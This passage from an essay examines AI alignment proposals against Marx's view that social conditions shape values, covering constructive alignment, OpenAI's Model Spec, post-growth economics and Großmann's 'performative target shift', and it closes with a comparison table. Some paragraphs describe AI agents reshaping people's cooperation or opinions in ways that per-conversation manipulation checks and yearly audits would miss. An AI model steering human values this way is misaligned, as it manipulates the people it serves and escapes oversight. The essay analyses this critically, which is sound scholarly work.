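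*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, concentrates on how preferences form. It distinguishes four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. All four can change, subject to fixed conditions on the process. These conditions limit inner conflict, later regret and manipulation, and require that changes rest on good evidence and that people keep the power to act when the future is uncertain.

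Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which researchers added autonomous agents to a network of people. The agents encouraged cooperation only between particular pairs, but cooperation rose across the network. The agents had altered who cooperated with whom, which is a small change in social relations and so comes close to Marx's subject. Safeguards that check one user's conversations for manipulation could easily miss such a change, because each message might be harmless.

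The limit on a person's total inner conflict over time could also stop changes that Marx would have welcomed. Suppose a weaver in a dull, settled job has a conflict of 0.1 a week, which comes to 10 over a hundred weeks. If she joined a strike, she would be badly torn for twenty weeks, at 1.0 a week, and then at peace, for a total of 20. With a ceiling of 15, her assistant would have to steer her away from the strike. The formula also allows distant weeks to count for less, which would make the strike look even worse compared with staying at work, because its peaceful weeks come last.

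Kanwal and Tran could answer that a strike may give the weaver more power over her life, which is another of their conditions. That seems right, but then somebody has to decide how much conflict the extra power is worth. This puts the designers in the position of Robert Owen, who tried to improve his workers by arranging their surroundings. The designers' idea of a healthy change in values came from their own surroundings, and their conditions include no way for the weaver to revise them.

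### Rules that a company can rewrite

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already uses a target that changes. Since 2024 it has published and revised a Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, a group from several departments approves the final text, and the writers usually aim to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do now. In the polls on married women's work, opinion moved by about a point a year, so rules written that far ahead could easily keep up.

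OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains rules that differ in how easily people can set them aside. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions, such as the one against helping someone build a bomb. They can change the defaults, such as tone and, if a user explicitly asks, point of view. What OpenAI calls red-line principles rank above both. The document introduces these principles by calling human safety and human rights "paramount" to the company's mission.

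OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five central values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the change on the grounds that more capable models need to understand people's values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the red lines had not changed. But OpenAI removed the sections on loving humanity and being curious when it cut style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects from a level that users cannot override to one that they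 can.

The new text rejects the central idea of extrapolated volition. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model would undermine people's agency if it decided for itself what they truly want or what a later society should choose. The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made. Under this rule, Jayamma's assistant could mention what the men at the kiln earn, but it could not write to the owner on the grounds that a better-informed Jayamma would want it to.

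OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company sought public advice by asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model told to apply the Spec. This figure is hard to interpret because the model had already learned from data about human preferences, and might have agreed with people fairly often whatever the Spec contained. The researchers chose the questions, required participants to read English, and did not ask them to approve the resulting changes. OpenAI adopted some proposals and set others aside. It also admits that its methods don't yet capture how principles shift over time.

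The content of the Spec can change, but OpenAI keeps the authority to change it. Marx and Engels would hardly have been surprised to find the owners of such a system writing down its values. They might have pointed to the preamble, which lists maintaining OpenAI's licence to operate as a goal, alongside deploying models that empower people and preventing serious harm. That goal reflects a company's interest in staying in business. OpenAI also states in the Spec that it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. Readers can check these promises against the company's behaviour, which they could not do if the values were only implicit in a reward model.

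OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution with case law, and argues that published rules restrain change because any change has to be explicit. This is a good reason to write rules down. But a country's constitutional court usually did not write the constitution it interprets. Voters can also remove a legislature, while people who dislike the Spec can criticise it or use another company's model. It is very new for a private company to set the moral defaults for a large part of the world's conversations, and people in fifty years may not think it should have had that power.

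### Changing the economy first

Many companies could publish excellent specifications and still compete in ways that harm people. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that society has to align its economic system with human values before it can expect to align AI. They are post-growth economists and sustainability researchers, who want rich countries to pursue wellbeing within the planet's limits instead of GDP growth. They argue that developers now compete for profit and speed, and that these incentives work against safety and ethics. They add that AI depends heavily on insecure data work in poorer countries, while a few companies in richer countries capture the value.

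O'Neill and colleagues go further and write that building general AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. This is the least convincing step, because engineers train models on ratings, written rules and tasks, none of which has to involve GDP. It is more plausible that a company that needs its revenue to rise every year has a reason to prefer systems that people use more and more. Using those systems may then change what people want, as Marx's remark that production creates the consumer suggests.

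Their remedies include treating AI as a commons, capping its use of resources, preferring tools that increase people's autonomy to agents that act for them, and replacing optimisation with satisficing, or aiming for a result that is good enough. The example of Bob and his conspiracy theories shows what satisficing could do. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scored an average of 10 points a step and converting him scored 80, so an AI that maximised the score converted him. An AI that only had to average 8 could leave him alone, but if its owners set the threshold at 20, it would have to convert him to succeed.

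These proposals depend on who decides what is enough. O'Neill and colleagues use the Doughnut, which has a floor of social needs and a ceiling of planetary boundaries. The ceiling is the most fixed part of any of these proposals, because changes in human values don't alter how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, although people can disagree about how much risk to accept. The floor is less fixed. Marx wrote in *Capital* that a worker's needs include a "historical and moral element", and a minimum drawn up in the year 1200 would not have included literacy.

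Of these writers, O'Neill and colleagues are the closest to Marx in where they look for the cause. He was much keener on the growth of productive power than they are, and he would also have questioned the word "first". If the present economy formed people's values, reformers who want to align the economy with human values are judging it by a standard it helped to produce. Marx's answer was that people change their circumstances and themselves at the same time.

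East German attitudes changed slowly after 1990, which also suggests a practical difficulty. If an economy were reformed tomorrow, many people in it would still have today's preferences, and engineers would still be training AI systems on those preferences.

### When the AI moves its own target

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann argues that changing the target in any of these ways will not make alignment solvable. He makes three claims: human values do not define one stable target; no general method can guarantee that a complex system will meet even a definite target in every situation; and systems that each meet their targets can still do harm together. Some of the evidence for the second claim consists of worst-case proofs, which Großmann accepts do not rule out guarantees on narrow tasks. For the third, he cites a simulation in which each agent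 counts as aligned if it keeps to its own default opinion, but pressure to conform can push the whole population to the opposite opinion.

The most relevant idea here is what Großmann calls performative target shift, the possibility that an AI system's actions will change the values people later use to judge it. For example, people who deal with AI agents every day may gradually become more willing to let them act alone. Developers who then updated their rules to match public opinion would be following a change that their own products had caused.

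A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 51% of people approve of letting AI agents sign contracts. Every year the developers set their assistants to agree with the majority, and every year the assistants win over 5% of those who disagree. After ten years the dissenters have fallen from 49% to $49 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 29\%$, so 71% approve. If only 49% had approved at the start, the assistants would have argued the other way, and after ten years 29% would approve. The two cases start two points apart and end 42 points apart, though nobody has learned anything about contracts. In both cases, a yearly audit would have found the assistants in agreement with the public every time.

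A target isn't necessarily arbitrary because people revise it. Großmann's discussion of hindsight helps show why. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its action might well have counted as aligned by the standards of the time, and it would be odd to take that back because Transformers did harm decades later. Großmann therefore holds that people should judge alignment by a target fixed beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known. A dated specification can provide such a target. People can judge a model released in November 2026 by the October 2026 text, even if the 2030 text is different.

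That makes the target definite at any one time, but it does not show that each new version improves on the last. People need reasons to think it does, and it matters whether those reasons depend on the AI's influence. In the contracts example, the only thing that changed was how often people had heard the majority view. If approval had risen because agents had signed a million contracts with fewer mistakes than lawyers make, that reason would hold regardless of what the assistants had told people. The women near Mahabubnagar had a reason of this kind for wanting clean water.

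Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to formal methods for reasoning about norms that can make this more exact. One kind starts with a list of arguments and records which of them attack which others. A set of arguments is defensible if its members do not attack one another and every outside argument that attacks a member is attacked by a member in return. Suppose that in 1936 one person argues that a wife whose husband has work should leave the jobs to other families, and another argues that adults should choose their own work. The two arguments attack each other, so each is defensible by itself, and the method does not decide between them. Now someone adds that jobs are plentiful and no other family would go without. This defeats the first argument, and only the second is still defensible. If a slump returned, someone could add that too, and both positions would be defensible again. Each time,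 the conclusion changes because of an added argument that anyone can inspect.

The method takes the list of arguments as given. Marx's point applies to that list, because what gets onto it depends on who can read, who owns the newspapers and who has time to attend meetings. AI systems will increasingly write the arguments too. Developers could record which evidence came from sources their systems had not influenced, but this will get harder as more people use AI to find and summarise evidence.

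The fixed parts of these proposals (extrapolation, equal standing, fair hearings and reflective endorsement) also have histories, and Marx gives good grounds to suspect that some of them suit the society that produced them. But having a history does not make a standard wrong, just as it does not make arithmetic wrong. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and socialist, compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, without ever docking. They can replace any plank while standing on others. On this view, a target for AI needs some fixed parts at any given time, but no part has to stay fixed permanently.

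Großmann might accept much of this. He wants society to monitor the effects of AI continually, reassess which uses need restricting, and hold the people who deploy it responsible. He mainly disagrees with people who expect to solve alignment once and for all.

The table compares the proposals. The last column is an inference from Marx's claim, since none of the proposals starts from that claim.

| Proposal | What stays fixed | What can change | Who decides | Difficulty if Marx is right |
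|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | The initial method of extrapolation | Every particular wish | Programmers first, then simulated people | Simulated people have to grow up in some set of social relations |
| Role norms | The roles and the equal standing of the parties | The norms for each role | Everyone with a stake in the role | The economy shapes both the roles and the bargaining power |
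| Fair process | The process | The principles it produces | Participants, after someone has designed the process | People may not claim what they have learned not to expect |
| Shared abstract values | Schwartz's list | The weights and the interpretation | People and AI systems, by negotiation | Social conditions shape the weights, which settle most disputes |
| Constructive alignment | Conditions on how preferences form | The preferences | Whoever sets the limits | The limits may suppress conflicts that would change society |
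| Model Spec | OpenAI's authority to revise, and so far its red lines | Other values, rules and defaults | OpenAI, with some public advice | The owner of the system writes its values |
| Economic alignment first | Planetary boundaries and a floor of needs | Economic institutions and the wants they create | Whoever has the power to reform the economy | The present economy formed the reformers' values too |
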